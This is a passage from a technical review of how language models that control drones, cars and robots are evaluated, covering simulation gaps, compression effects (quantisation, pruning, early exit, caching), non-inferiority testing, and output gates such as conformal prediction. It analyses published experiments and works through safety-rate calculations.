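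A closed-loop score does not necessarily measure safety. The Driving Score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle therefore scores 60, the same as a car that stops without incident after 60% of the route. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) reports at-fault collisions separately, but counts only those at the front or side of the car. If a model braked for no reason on a motorway and another vehicle hit the back of its car, that crash would not count.

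Open-loop tests may be more useful for comparing versions of one model. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Waymo's researchers in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as one type of model received more data and computing power, but this pattern did not hold across different types. Developers could test whether it holds for a model before and after quantisation.

### What simulation misses

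Even closed-loop results depend on how realistic the simulator is. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested six agents that navigate by following written directions. Simulators for this task commonly let an agent that hits an obstacle slide along it. Under that rule, 38.5% to 56.8% of the successful runs included contact with an obstacle. When the simulator blocked the agent instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

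*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving test into six parts that may be real or simulated: the road and weather, other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's position, the car's physical response, and the control computer. A simulation that is easier than reality creates false confidence by hiding failures, while one that is harder creates false alarms.

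DrivingBench reports details that a simulator can easily leave out. The Corolla's steering motor worked only once the car was rolling, so a large turn took about 4.0 seconds from rest and 1.9 seconds on the move. In one attempt, the model commanded 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s. A simulated car with ideal steering and speed control would have been easier to drive.

Delay also contributes to the gap between simulation and reality. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends publishing the full spread of delays, measuring how performance changes as the delay grows, and checking for a "performance flip", where the system that wins in simulation loses on the track.

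Another way to measure the gap is to calculate how much performance survives. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) divides a model's score after conversion for a real vehicle by its original score. Such a ratio is easy to read but can hide what matters most. In an invented example, engineers run the same 100 scenarios in a simulator and on a test track:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
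| **Passes in simulation** | 85 | 5 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 6 | 4 |

The simulator misses five of the nine real failures, even though the system passes 90 scenarios in simulation and 91 on the track. The ratio of these totals, 101%, makes the simulator look almost perfect. For a safety claim, engineers need the paired results for each scenario, above all the number of scenarios that the system passes in simulation but fails on the track.

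Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but only 61 used more than one type of measure, such as both sensor realism and safety outcomes. More realistic images don't by themselves show that tests in the simulator and on the road would give the same result. There is even less evidence for general language models, since MissionBench has no real flights and DrivingBench has no simulated version of its course.

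### General models and conventional systems that take their advice

The trials show that a general-purpose model can sometimes complete a simple physical task without being trained for it, which would have been surprising two years earlier. They also show that the models tested were nowhere near reliable enough to control a vehicle on their own, even at walking pace. The failures involved perception and planning as well as delay, so faster computers alone would not fix them.

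The results do not apply to a conventional control system that uses a language model only for advice. In DrivingBench, the model had to find the lane, choose the steering and respond fast enough for the moving car, with little other software between its commands and the wheels. In a conventional system, other software does all of that many times a second. If the model only recommends a route, a 20-second delay may make the car miss a turning, but the car still keeps its lane and brakes for pedestrians. Likewise, Waymo's crash record is not evidence of how well a general model drives.

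A language model that only advises a controller can still make the system less safe. In the simulated drone landings by Cai and colleagues, the model's advice sharply lowered the conventional controller's success rate when the model had no store of safety rules, and greatly raised it when the model had one. A score for the model flying by itself could not have predicted both effects. To measure the effect of advice, a developer has to run the complete system through the same scenarios with the advice switched on, switched off and deliberately wrong.

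## Experiments on methods that save computing resources

Developers usually have to shrink a model or speed it up before it can run on a drone or in a car. *From Prompts to Protection* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an overview of language models for public safety drones, states that compression makes this possible "without compromising performance" but does not test the claim. Other teams have run compressed robot and driving models in closed loop. Some compressed versions did as well as the originals, while others failed every task, and the usual scores often did not predict these failures.

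### Changed answers behind an unchanged score

Quantisation can change many of a model's answers with little effect on its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantisation makes 60 of its right answers wrong and 60 of its wrong answers right. The score is still 70%, although 12% of the answers have changed between right and wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They tested six quantisation schemes on seven sets of questions, including MMLU. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

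Most flips occur where the model's top two options had similar probabilities, because quantisation shifts the probabilities only a little. The top two options are more often close when the answer is wrong. In a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed, and enough of the wrong ones became correct to keep the score steady.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two scores were exactly equal, but in 128 of these the compressed model got different questions right. The typical share of answers that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in score. The median share of flipped answers was 4.8% for newer releases from one vendor and 13.7% for community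 versions of 2023 models. Compression therefore seems to change models' answers less than it used to, though this may be partly because some of the newer models were much larger.

Counting flips requires a set of questions with known answers. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a measure that works on any text: total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' probabilities for the next token. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of tokens that changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The ratio was lower on program code for two newer models, so a team generating PLC code would need to check it on such code. The measure estimates how many decisions change, but not how many of the changes are harmful.

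The changes are also concentrated in harder cases. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) measured flips in quantised reward models, which score other models' answers. The flip rate reached 12–13% on deliberately tricky comparisons but stayed in the low single digits on easy ones. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), earlier research found that 4-bit quantisation lowers the probability a model gives to the right answer, mostly where the original was already unsure. An output gate tuned on the original model may therefore need a new threshold.

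Compression can damage one ability and leave another almost untouched. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) reports results for a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, when it kept only 96 of the tokens that represent each picture. With one reduction method, its score for recognising whether an object was present went from 86.3% to 86.1%, but its score for reading text in pictures fell from 88.6% to 46.7%. A car with such a model might detect a road sign but be unable to read it. Compression can also weaken safety behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which quantised models refused harmful requests less reliably while their ability scores held steady.

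### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds a model's weights and, in some schemes, its activations, the intermediate values that the model computes from each input. Rounding a layer's weights makes its output slightly wrong, and the error carries into every later layer. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) explains that the error can grow further in a closed loop, because it takes the robot into situations where the quantised model may make larger errors. Language models often lose little performance when developers store their weights in 2 bits, but applying the strongest 2-bit methods to whole robot models reduced success rates under altered conditions by 4 to 62 percentage points.

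At 4 bits the results are much better. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) compared five quantisation methods on four vision-language-action models over more than 180,000 episodes. Nearly all the episodes were on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, or on LIBERO-plus, which repeats those tasks with changes to the camera angle, lighting, wording, object layout and other conditions. The table gives the change in success rate from the unquantised model, in percentage points.

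| Robot model and method | Standard tasks | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| GR00T N1.5, plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA, 4 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA, AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant, 4 bits | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant, 3 bits | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Plain rounding did better at 4 bits than QuantVLA and ActQuant, two quantisation methods designed for robot models. *QuantVLA* (2026) reported that its quantised models outperformed the originals. For GR00T, that result came from 200 episodes, and the advantage disappeared when Bukhari and colleagues ran 2,000. Under the strongest alterations, the QuantVLA version succeeded in 43.8% of tasks and the original in 56.2%.

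In a rare failure during these tests, with one combination of method (AWQ) and software, a single camera frame produced a number too large for the 16-bit format, and the program crashed. Of the 432 episodes that had run in that set of tasks, 97.7% were successful. The usual offline check, which compares the model's actions with recorded ones, had not detected the problem. On a drone, the same crash would stop the planner in mid-flight.

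Quantisation reliably reduced memory use but seldom made models faster. On an H100, a data-centre processor, 4-bit versions of π0.5 needed 3.0–3.5 GiB of memory instead of 7.0. But with standard software libraries, each decision took 74–89 milliseconds instead of 67 and used 15.5–17.5 joules instead of 13.8. On the smaller L4 processor, the 4-bit versions were 4–7% faster with the most suitable software. On the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, every 4-bit version that Bukhari and colleagues timed was 13–93% slower than its 16-bit original.

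Smaller weights speed up a computation only if it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, as happens when a model writes text one token at a time. The layers of π0.5 that developers usually quantise process the images and the instruction in a single pass, where arithmetic takes most of the time. The processor also has to convert the small weights back before it can use them. In the official version of π0.5, those layers accounted for 11 of the 131 milliseconds per decision. Even if they took no time, the model would be only 1.09 times as fast.

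A label such as "4-bit" also leaves out which layers the developer quantised. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rounded weights and activations in part of π0.5 to 4 bits without calibration. The success rate rose from 7.0% with 126 layers quantised to 70.5% with 167. In *FoldQuantVLA*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GR00T N1.7 on physical robots. A uniform 4-bit version completed 80.0% of 80 attempts. Keeping some layers at 8 bits raised this to 92.5% and added 1 millisecond of delay. Two products that use 4-bit versions of the same model may therefore behave quite differently.

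### Pruning

A common form of pruning keeps two weights in every group of four and sets the others to zero, because some processors can skip the zeros. The developer uses a score to choose which weights to remove, such as the size of each weight or how strongly typical inputs activate it. Errors arise when a removed weight had a low score but matters for the task.

In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of two robot models in this pattern. The task success rate fell from 85.2% to 0% for OpenVLA, which controls an arm, and from 43.0% to 0% for NaVILA, which guides a walking robot. The share of episodes with a safety violation also rose, from 33.4% to as much as 51.6% for OpenVLA and from 23.0% to between 46% and 100% for NaVILA, depending on the pruning score.

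The same pruning had reduced the average accuracy of Llama 2 70B on language tests by only 3–7%. Part of the difference may be due to size, since Llama 2 70B has about ten times as many parameters as the robot models. LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model closer to them in size, lost 12.5% in earlier work. Even so, a developer who relied on language tests would have expected the robot to be usable.

On the Jetson Thor, pruning cut OpenVLA's time per decision from 797 to 434 milliseconds. Jabbour and colleagues then added a small correction to each pruned layer. This restored NaVILA's success rate to 44% and kept much of the saving in time and memory.

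The score used to choose which parts of a model to delete can determine whether the pruned model still works. VLA-Adapter, another robot model, has 24 connections between the part that interprets images and the part that generates movements. In *PruneCheck*, Tran, Doan and colleagues (2026) deleted all but one. When they kept the connection that ranked highest on a published score called Block Influence, success on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 0%. When they instead chose the connection by running the candidates in closed loop, the pruned model succeeded in 91.8% of 500 episodes on another set of tasks, compared with 93.0% for the original. Testing the candidates this way takes 6 to 9 hours on one graphics processor. The pruned model was not measurably faster overall, because the deleted connections had accounted for little of the running time.

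Pruned models can also be weaker under altered conditions, as LoopQ found for quantised models. In *SPAR* (2026), a pruned robot model nearly matched the original on standard LIBERO after retraining but was 6.25 points worse on LIBERO-plus.

Developers often combine pruning, retraining and quantisation. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) tested a simulated car after each stage, with eight runs in each of five kinds of scenario.

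1. Pruning removed 92% of the network's weights, and the car failed all five kinds.
2. The team trained the pruned network to imitate the original on examples from all five, and it passed all five.
3. They rounded this version to 8-bit integers. In the stop-sign scenario it completed only three of eight runs, because it stopped at the line and never moved off again.
4. They also made an 8-bit version by a different route, with rounding included in the training. It drove through the stop line in four of eight runs, and in seven of eight when there were also pedestrians.

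If the versions had been ranked by how closely their actions matched the original's, the car that ran the stop line would have placed above the one that froze. The 8-bit version of the unpruned network passed every test, so the damage came from combining pruning with 8-bit conversion. The network has only 74,000 parameters, includes no language model and drives in a toy town, so the numbers do not transfer to larger systems. The experiment still shows that one compression step can produce either a nuisance or a hazard at the same spot on the road.

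### Early exit

The typical error in early exit is to stop at a provisional answer that the remaining layers would have corrected.

*DeeAD* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to ORION, a driving model with 32 layers. It accepts a provisional path if the path's average distance from a reference route is below a set tolerance.

| Version | Time per decision | Average path error | Predicted collisions |
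|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 381 ms | 0.67 m | 0.47% |
| Exit within 0.5 m of the route | 322 ms | 0.58 m | 0.42% |
| Exit within 2 m of the route | 270 ms | 1.13 m | 0.45% |
| Fixed exit, without the check | 305 ms | 1.63 m | 1.32% |

The check matters because the fixed exit almost tripled the predicted collisions and saved less time. But this was an open-loop test, which cannot show whether the car would have stayed safe. The rule may also accept a path that leads into a pedestrian, because the reference path can be a plain navigation route, which does not include pedestrians. An error of 2 metres is more than half the width of a typical lane.

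A related system, *Nav-EE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses the route to decide in advance how many of the model's layers the next task will need, for example before a junction. In a real vehicle, it cut the model's delay from 600 to 300 milliseconds. Its weak point would be events that can't be predicted from the route.

The exit rule can also end reasoning too soon. In *Think Less, Act Early* (2026), a robot model reached 98.3% success with an average of 2.3 reasoning steps and a delay of 145 milliseconds. More steps brought no improvement, while a very low threshold caused early exits and more failures.

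### Routing and caching

Routing fails when the router, the program that picks a model for each request, classifies a hard request as easy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are hard and the router sends 10 of those to a small model, which gets them wrong. Overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but a fifth of the hard requests now fail. No published experiment appears to have measured this effect for language models that control drones, industrial equipment or cars.

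Caching systems differ in what they store. *VLN-Cache* (2026) stores and reuses intermediate results for the parts of a camera image that have not changed since the last frame. *ActionCache* (2026) stores past movements. If the current situation is similar enough to a stored one, the robot starts from the old movement and refines it briefly or not at all. This is dangerous when the system rates two scenes as almost identical but they differ in a detail that matters, such as a child at the kerb.

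### A drone that reuses its verdicts

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, built a drone that combines several of these methods. It runs a 4-bit language model with half a billion parameters on a Jetson Orin NX.

1. A vision network looks for people, cars and trucks ten times a second.
2. When a kind of object appears for the first time, the language model receives its name, a description of the scene and entries from a store of safety rules. It answers whether the object can move and how large a zone to keep clear, which takes about 0.8 seconds.
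3. The drone stores this verdict and applies it to every later object of the same kind.
4. A conventional planner steers around the zones.

In 20 simulated flights through a town, the complete system averaged 0.45 collision events per flight, compared with 1.35 for a planner that treated all obstacles alike. A difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Its route was longer, though, at 69 metres instead of 55.

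These flights tested only the stored verdicts. Before take-off, the team had filled the cache with verdicts for people, cars and trucks, the only objects the vision network searched for. The language model therefore received no queries during any flight, and an unfamiliar object could not have triggered one. A hand-written table with the same three entries would have produced the same result. The team acknowledges this limitation and leaves unfamiliar objects to future work.

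The study also reports landing trials in which the complete system succeeded in 96% of attempts in an open field, 74% in a town and 80% at a forest edge. These figures, and those for the two comparison methods, are identical to the ones Cai and colleagues published in 2025 for LLM-Land, in which a larger model read every scene description. They may therefore not describe the new, cached system.

Reusing a verdict also discards the context that was the reason for using a language model. The scene description influences only the first verdict for each kind of object, so a parked truck and a moving one get the same zone. To test the model itself, the team would have to empty the cache, let the vision network report other objects, such as a cyclist or a crane, count the wrong verdicts, and measure how long the drone flew without a verdict.

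### When a faster model is safer

The same study gives a good reason to compress models. Sending one picture to a cloud model over the drone's radio link would take about 8 seconds, and the answer would arrive about 10 seconds after the picture was taken. At 1 metre per second, the drone would have flown 10 metres by then. A small onboard model that is sometimes wrong may therefore be much safer than a better model whose answers always arrive too late.

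A compressed model can fail less often than the original, even if it makes more wrong choices, because it answers faster. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies, the original model chooses wrongly in 5 and answers too late in 40, while a compressed version chooses wrongly in 10 and answers too late in 5. The original fails 45 times and the compressed version 15 times. Delay can also cause wrong choices, as Ramabadran and colleagues noted of models that committed to a plan based on an old image.

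*RT-VLA* (2026) describes a smaller driving model trained to copy a larger one. In one simulated scene, the smaller model was steering around a vehicle ahead after 1.5 seconds, while the larger one took 27.5 seconds to reach the same stage. This is a single chosen scene, and the larger model's long delay probably reflects a different decision as well as slower computation.

Methods other than compression can also make a model faster, and they can carry less risk. In Bukhari and colleagues' tests on the H100, compiling the unquantised π0.5 into more efficient code cut its time per decision from 124 to 32 milliseconds and halved its energy use. These gains were far larger than those from any quantisation method, and compiling left every weight unchanged.

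### A non-inferiority test

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The same design suits a comparison of a compressed model with the original. In the earlier example, a drone's planner may send it towards the edge of its permitted area at most once in 10 flight hours, with a geofence to stop it. Missions last 12 minutes, so the limit is 2% of missions. Earlier tests have shown that the original planner does this in at most 1% of missions.

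1. **Choose the margin from the hazard.** The compressed planner may be worse by at most 1 percentage point (2% − 1%), so the margin m is 0.01.
2. **Run both versions on the same cases.** The developer draws missions from the operational domain and simulates each one twice from the same starting state, with each version on the computer that will carry it. An answer that arrives too late counts as it would in flight, which gives a faster version credit for its speed.
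3. **Count the discordant pairs.** In b missions only the compressed version fails, and in c missions only the original does. Missions with the same outcome for both do not affect the difference.
4. **Calculate the upper limit.** With 95% confidence, the compressed version's extra failure rate is below (b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of missions. It passes if this is less than m.

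The number of missions depends on d, the share that will be discordant:

n = 6.18 × d/m²

This gives an 80% chance of passing if the two versions are equally good. If each version fails in 1% of missions and they never fail in the same mission, d is 2%, and the test needs 6.18 × 0.02/0.0001, or about 1,237 missions. If half of each version's failures coincide, d is 1% and 619 missions are enough. Singh uses this formula to show that two versions differ by less than m in either direction, but a two-sided test needs a factor of about 8.56. The factor of 6.18 is correct for a one-sided test, which is the relevant one for safety.

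Suppose the 1,237 missions produce 14 failures by the compressed version alone and 10 by the original alone. The upper limit is 0.97%, and the compressed version passes. With 15 and 9, the limit is 1.14%, and the compressed version fails. An ordinary test for a difference would give p = 0.31 in the second case, so a developer might report that quantisation had no significant effect. But failing to detect a difference is much weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh examined had stated a margin beforehand.

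Tran and colleagues set a margin of 8 points in advance, but they applied it to the observed change rather than to the upper limit on the true loss. With their 150 starting states, a version that failed 12 that the original solved and solved 5 that the original failed would pass, although its true loss could exceed 9 points. They also did not derive the margin from a hazard.

If the compressed planner is truly half a point worse, it is still within the margin, but showing this takes about four times as many missions. The developer should report any extra rare cases separately because they would distort the 2% rate.

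Some disagreement between a compressed model and the original is not caused by compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work showing that answers can flip after a restart or a change of software or batch size. Comparing repeated runs of the original shows how much of this disagreement to expect. The software should otherwise be the same for both versions. In LoopQ, one unquantised π0.5 file lost 3.7 points on LIBERO-plus because it ran on a different engine.

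A developer who later prunes the quantised planner should compare the result with the original planner. If five successive changes are each compared only with the previous version, and each passes with a loss of just under 1 point, the last version could be almost 5 points worse than the original. Engineers should also examine each new failure individually, because the failure count doesn't distinguish between a drone that hovers at the boundary and one that flies at it at full speed.

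## Experiments on withholding or blocking uncertain outputs

Every language model, compressed or not, makes some errors, so developers also try to stop wrong outputs before they reach the machine. They use output gates, which estimate whether each answer is right, and runtime monitors, which check the machine itself.

### Thresholds, coverage and accepted errors

The research field behind output gates is called selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived the best rule for deciding when to reject a case, given how bad an error is compared with a rejection. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) measures a gate's coverage and selective risk, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, at a given threshold.

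In the earlier example, coverage was 70% (700 of 1,000 outputs) and selective risk was 5% (35 of 700). Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. At full coverage, the risk is the model's error rate. As coverage falls, the risk also falls if the score is useful, but stays flat if the score is useless, because the gate then withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate.

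The curve doesn't directly show what share of the errors the gate misses. The 35 missed errors would be 35% of the total if the 1,000 outputs contained 100 errors, but only 20% if they contained 175. A safety calculation requires this share, so a developer should also report the total number of errors.

Researchers often summarise a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than random.

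### Tests of confidence signals

The uncertainty signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigns to its own tokens, but many developers cannot obtain it. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT models are the only flagship family that still returns these probabilities. Claude models never did, and Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. Users of those models must rely on the confidence the model states in words, on agreement among several samples, or on a checker model.

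Agreement among a model's samples can be badly misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those cases. Newer models make far fewer errors on GPQA, so the 48% figure does not indicate how they would perform. But the method still has a weakness, because a model that has learned something false can repeat it in every sample.

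Ding also compared three signals on 50 GPQA questions: agreement, stated confidence, and the probability the model gave to its answer being true. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, too close to tell which signal is best from so few questions.

A model can check its own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports that this reduced the error rate among the more confident half of one small model's science answers from 46.2% to 32.1%. On TruthfulQA, however, self-checking was worse than token probabilities at ranking two other models' answers. Developers can also train a separate checker, but *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) cites research in which such checkers often failed outside their training domain.

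Robot models pose a further difficulty because they output movements instead of answers. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) is, by its own account, the first study of how well such models' confidence matches their success. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether the action probabilities of OpenVLA, the arm-control model that pruning had disabled in an earlier experiment, could identify attempts that would fail. The AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance, and the model can remain confident in its movements after the robot has missed its grasp.

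Godwin then trained the model on pairs of successful and failed attempts, which raised the AUROC to 0.73. The number of successful tasks fell from 58 to 55 out of 100. A small classifier using the original model's internal state reached 0.64, but the test was too small to show that the retrained model was better at detecting failures. The classifier leaves the controller unchanged, so it does not invalidate earlier tests of the controller's driving or flying.

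### Confidence after a change of domain

A threshold that works on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to extract the names of people, organisations and places from company filings. They then tested them on filings, financial news and general tweets without changing the thresholds. The table below gives the AUROCs. The first three rows are for a language model with half a billion parameters, and the last is for an older kind of network that labels each word.

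| Signal | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the extracted name alone | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Word-labelling network's probability | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The two signals that performed best on filings performed worst on tweets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the language model's drop comes from its fixed answer format, which is full of brackets and field names that it predicts almost perfectly whatever the text. Those tokens keep the overall probability high even when the name is wrong. Many systems send drone commands in similar formats, so a gate for them should probably score the coordinates rather than the whole message.

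On filings, accepting the 40% of sentences with the highest scores reduced the error rate from 34.3% to below 2%. The gate let through about 2% of the errors, but it withheld 60% of the sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no signal could identify a large enough group of good ones to be useful. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a system should check for a severe change of domain before it applies a gate to single outputs. For a drone, that could mean a separate check that the light, terrain and type of request lie within its operational domain.

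### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction sets the threshold to give a statistical guarantee. The model produces a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer with a probability that the developer chooses. For example, if a drone planner chooses among four actions, the developer could require a 90% probability that the set includes the right one.

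1. The developer collects 99 calibration cases with known right actions.
2. For each case, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high value means that the model did badly.
3. The developer sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
4. In a new case, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.15 (1 − 0.85).
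5. If the set has one action, the drone carries it out. If the model gives 0.70 to "hover" and 0.20 to "return home", both are in the set and the drone asks a person.

The method works because a new case that resembles the calibration cases is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Inaccurate probabilities from the model do not change the 90% chance, but they make the sets larger and the questions more frequent.

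The guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so a planner could be right in 97% of daytime cases and 57% of night cases and still reach 95% overall if 5% of cases are at night. The average also includes cases where the set contains several actions and the drone asks before acting. If only 40% of cases give a single action, up to a quarter of those actions could be wrong (10% ÷ 40%) without breaking the 90% guarantee.

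To guarantee an error rate of at most ε, the developer needs at least 1/ε − 1 labelled calibration cases, because with fewer the prediction set has to include every option. A limit of one error in 100,000 would require 99,999 cases.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to language-model planners in a system called KnowNo. The model proposes up to four next steps, a fifth option means "none of these", and the probabilities of the letters A to E serve as scores. Successive steps depend on each other, which breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction assumes. The paper therefore treats each whole mission as one case, scored by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step, so the guarantee applies to missions.

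In 50 trials, a robot arm that could ask a person for help sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

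Labelling 400 multi-step examples took Ren and colleagues about four hours. At that pace, 99,999 would take about 1,000 hours.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduced the number of questions by training a 1-billion-parameter planner to produce sets containing a single action. Its missions take place in a simulated grid of coloured objects.

| Target for correct missions | Correct missions | Steps with a question | Missions without any question |
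|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The share of failed missions falls from 3% in the first row to 1% in the last, while the planner asks 13 times as many questions. Safety targets for machinery are far stricter than a 99% success rate, and the table suggests that a planner required to meet them would ask at almost every step.

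Wang and colleagues also ran 80 missions with new objects and a smaller grid, without recalibrating, and 98.1% were correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the method works under distribution shift. The planner needed help on 6% of steps, less than on the original missions, so the new missions may have been easier.

The guarantee generally does not hold when the domain changes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that the prediction sets then often become too small and contain the right answer less often than guaranteed. They gave more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs, which improved reliability when they moved between subjects in the MMLU benchmark. The developer needs examples of the new inputs, but not their right answers. Reweighting cannot help if the right answer to the same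 input has changed, for example because a worn gripper now takes longer to close.

Larger sets restore the guarantee, but *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that a guarantee is of little use once the range of answers is too wide to support a decision. The paper also describes conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of an error rate. A developer could use this method to assign a larger loss to a flight towards people than to a blurred photograph, but it still requires exchangeable cases.

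### The rate of hazardous errors that remains

A safety target is usually a rate per hour, so a gate's results need converting:

residual hazardous rate = decisions per hour × error rate × share of errors missed × chance that a missed error is hazardous

Suppose a model makes 60 decisions an hour and 2% are wrong. The gate misses 10% of the errors, and 1% of the missed errors are hazardous.

60 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0012 per hour

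That is one hazardous output in about 833 hours, or every five weeks of continuous running. This rate is 120 times the SIL 1 limit for continuous use, which is 0.00001 per hour. If each hazardous output leads to a loss of control, the rate also slightly exceeds the one loss of control in 1,000 hours that SORA associates with SAIL III.

To reach the SIL 1 limit by improving the gate alone, the developer would have to cut the share of errors the gate misses from 10% to 0.083%. By the 3/n rule, the gate would have to catch 3,600 errors without missing any to show this with 95% confidence. At an error rate of 2%, the model would make that many errors in 180,000 decisions, or 3,000 hours of operation.

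The last factor in the formula is easy to get wrong because it applies only to the errors that pass the gate, which may differ from those the gate stops. Suppose 1% of all errors are hazardous, and the gate catches most of the harmless ones but misses half of the hazardous ones. The gate could still miss only 10% of errors overall, yet the hazardous rate would be 60 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.006 an hour, five times what it would be if the gate missed 10% of both kinds. This could easily happen if the hazardous errors come from rare scenes that the model confidently misreads.

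### How often a gate interrupts

A gate also withholds some correct outputs. In the same example, the gate stops 1.08 wrong outputs an hour. If it also stops 5% of the 58.8 correct ones, that adds 2.94 false alarms. The total is about four interventions an hour, nearly three-quarters of them unnecessary. One person supervising ten such drones would have to respond about every 90 seconds.

Fatigue and habit matter at that pace, because a reviewer who usually finds nothing wrong may begin to approve everything. If the reviewer wrongly approves one in ten of the errors that the gate stopped, another 0.108 wrong outputs an hour reach the drone. This nearly doubles the rate of wrong outputs reaching the drone, from the 0.12 an hour that the gate missed to 0.228.

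The developer could send doubtful cases to a larger model instead of a person. In Ding's data, this approach scored 30–36% on GPQA, while using one mid-sized model for every question scored 40%. The largest model answered the hard questions more consistently than the mid-sized model but no more accurately.

### Reaching a safe state in time

When a gate withholds a command, the machine is still moving, heating or filling. Withholding is safe only if a safe state exists and the machine reaches it before the hazard does harm:

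time to judge the output + time for the signal to arrive + time to reach the safe state < time until harm

The figures below are simple calculations for typical equipment.

| Equipment | Response to a withheld command | Time and distance | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor at 0.5 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² | Stop | 0.5 s, 0.13 m | Usually small, unless the belt runs through an oven |
| Drone at 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | Hover | 4 s, 40 m | The battery keeps draining, and other aircraft may be near |
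| The same drone, hovering at 100 m | Land at 2 m/s | 50 s | People or water may be below |
| Car at 100 km/h, braking gently at 2 m/s² | Pull over and stop | 14 s, 193 m | The car has to steer safely throughout, and needs a free place to stop |

The conveyor can normally stop quickly and stay stopped. Hovering only gives the drone more time, so the operator needs a second plan for when the battery runs low. The car cannot reach a safe state by doing nothing, so another system has to keep driving it for those 14 seconds.

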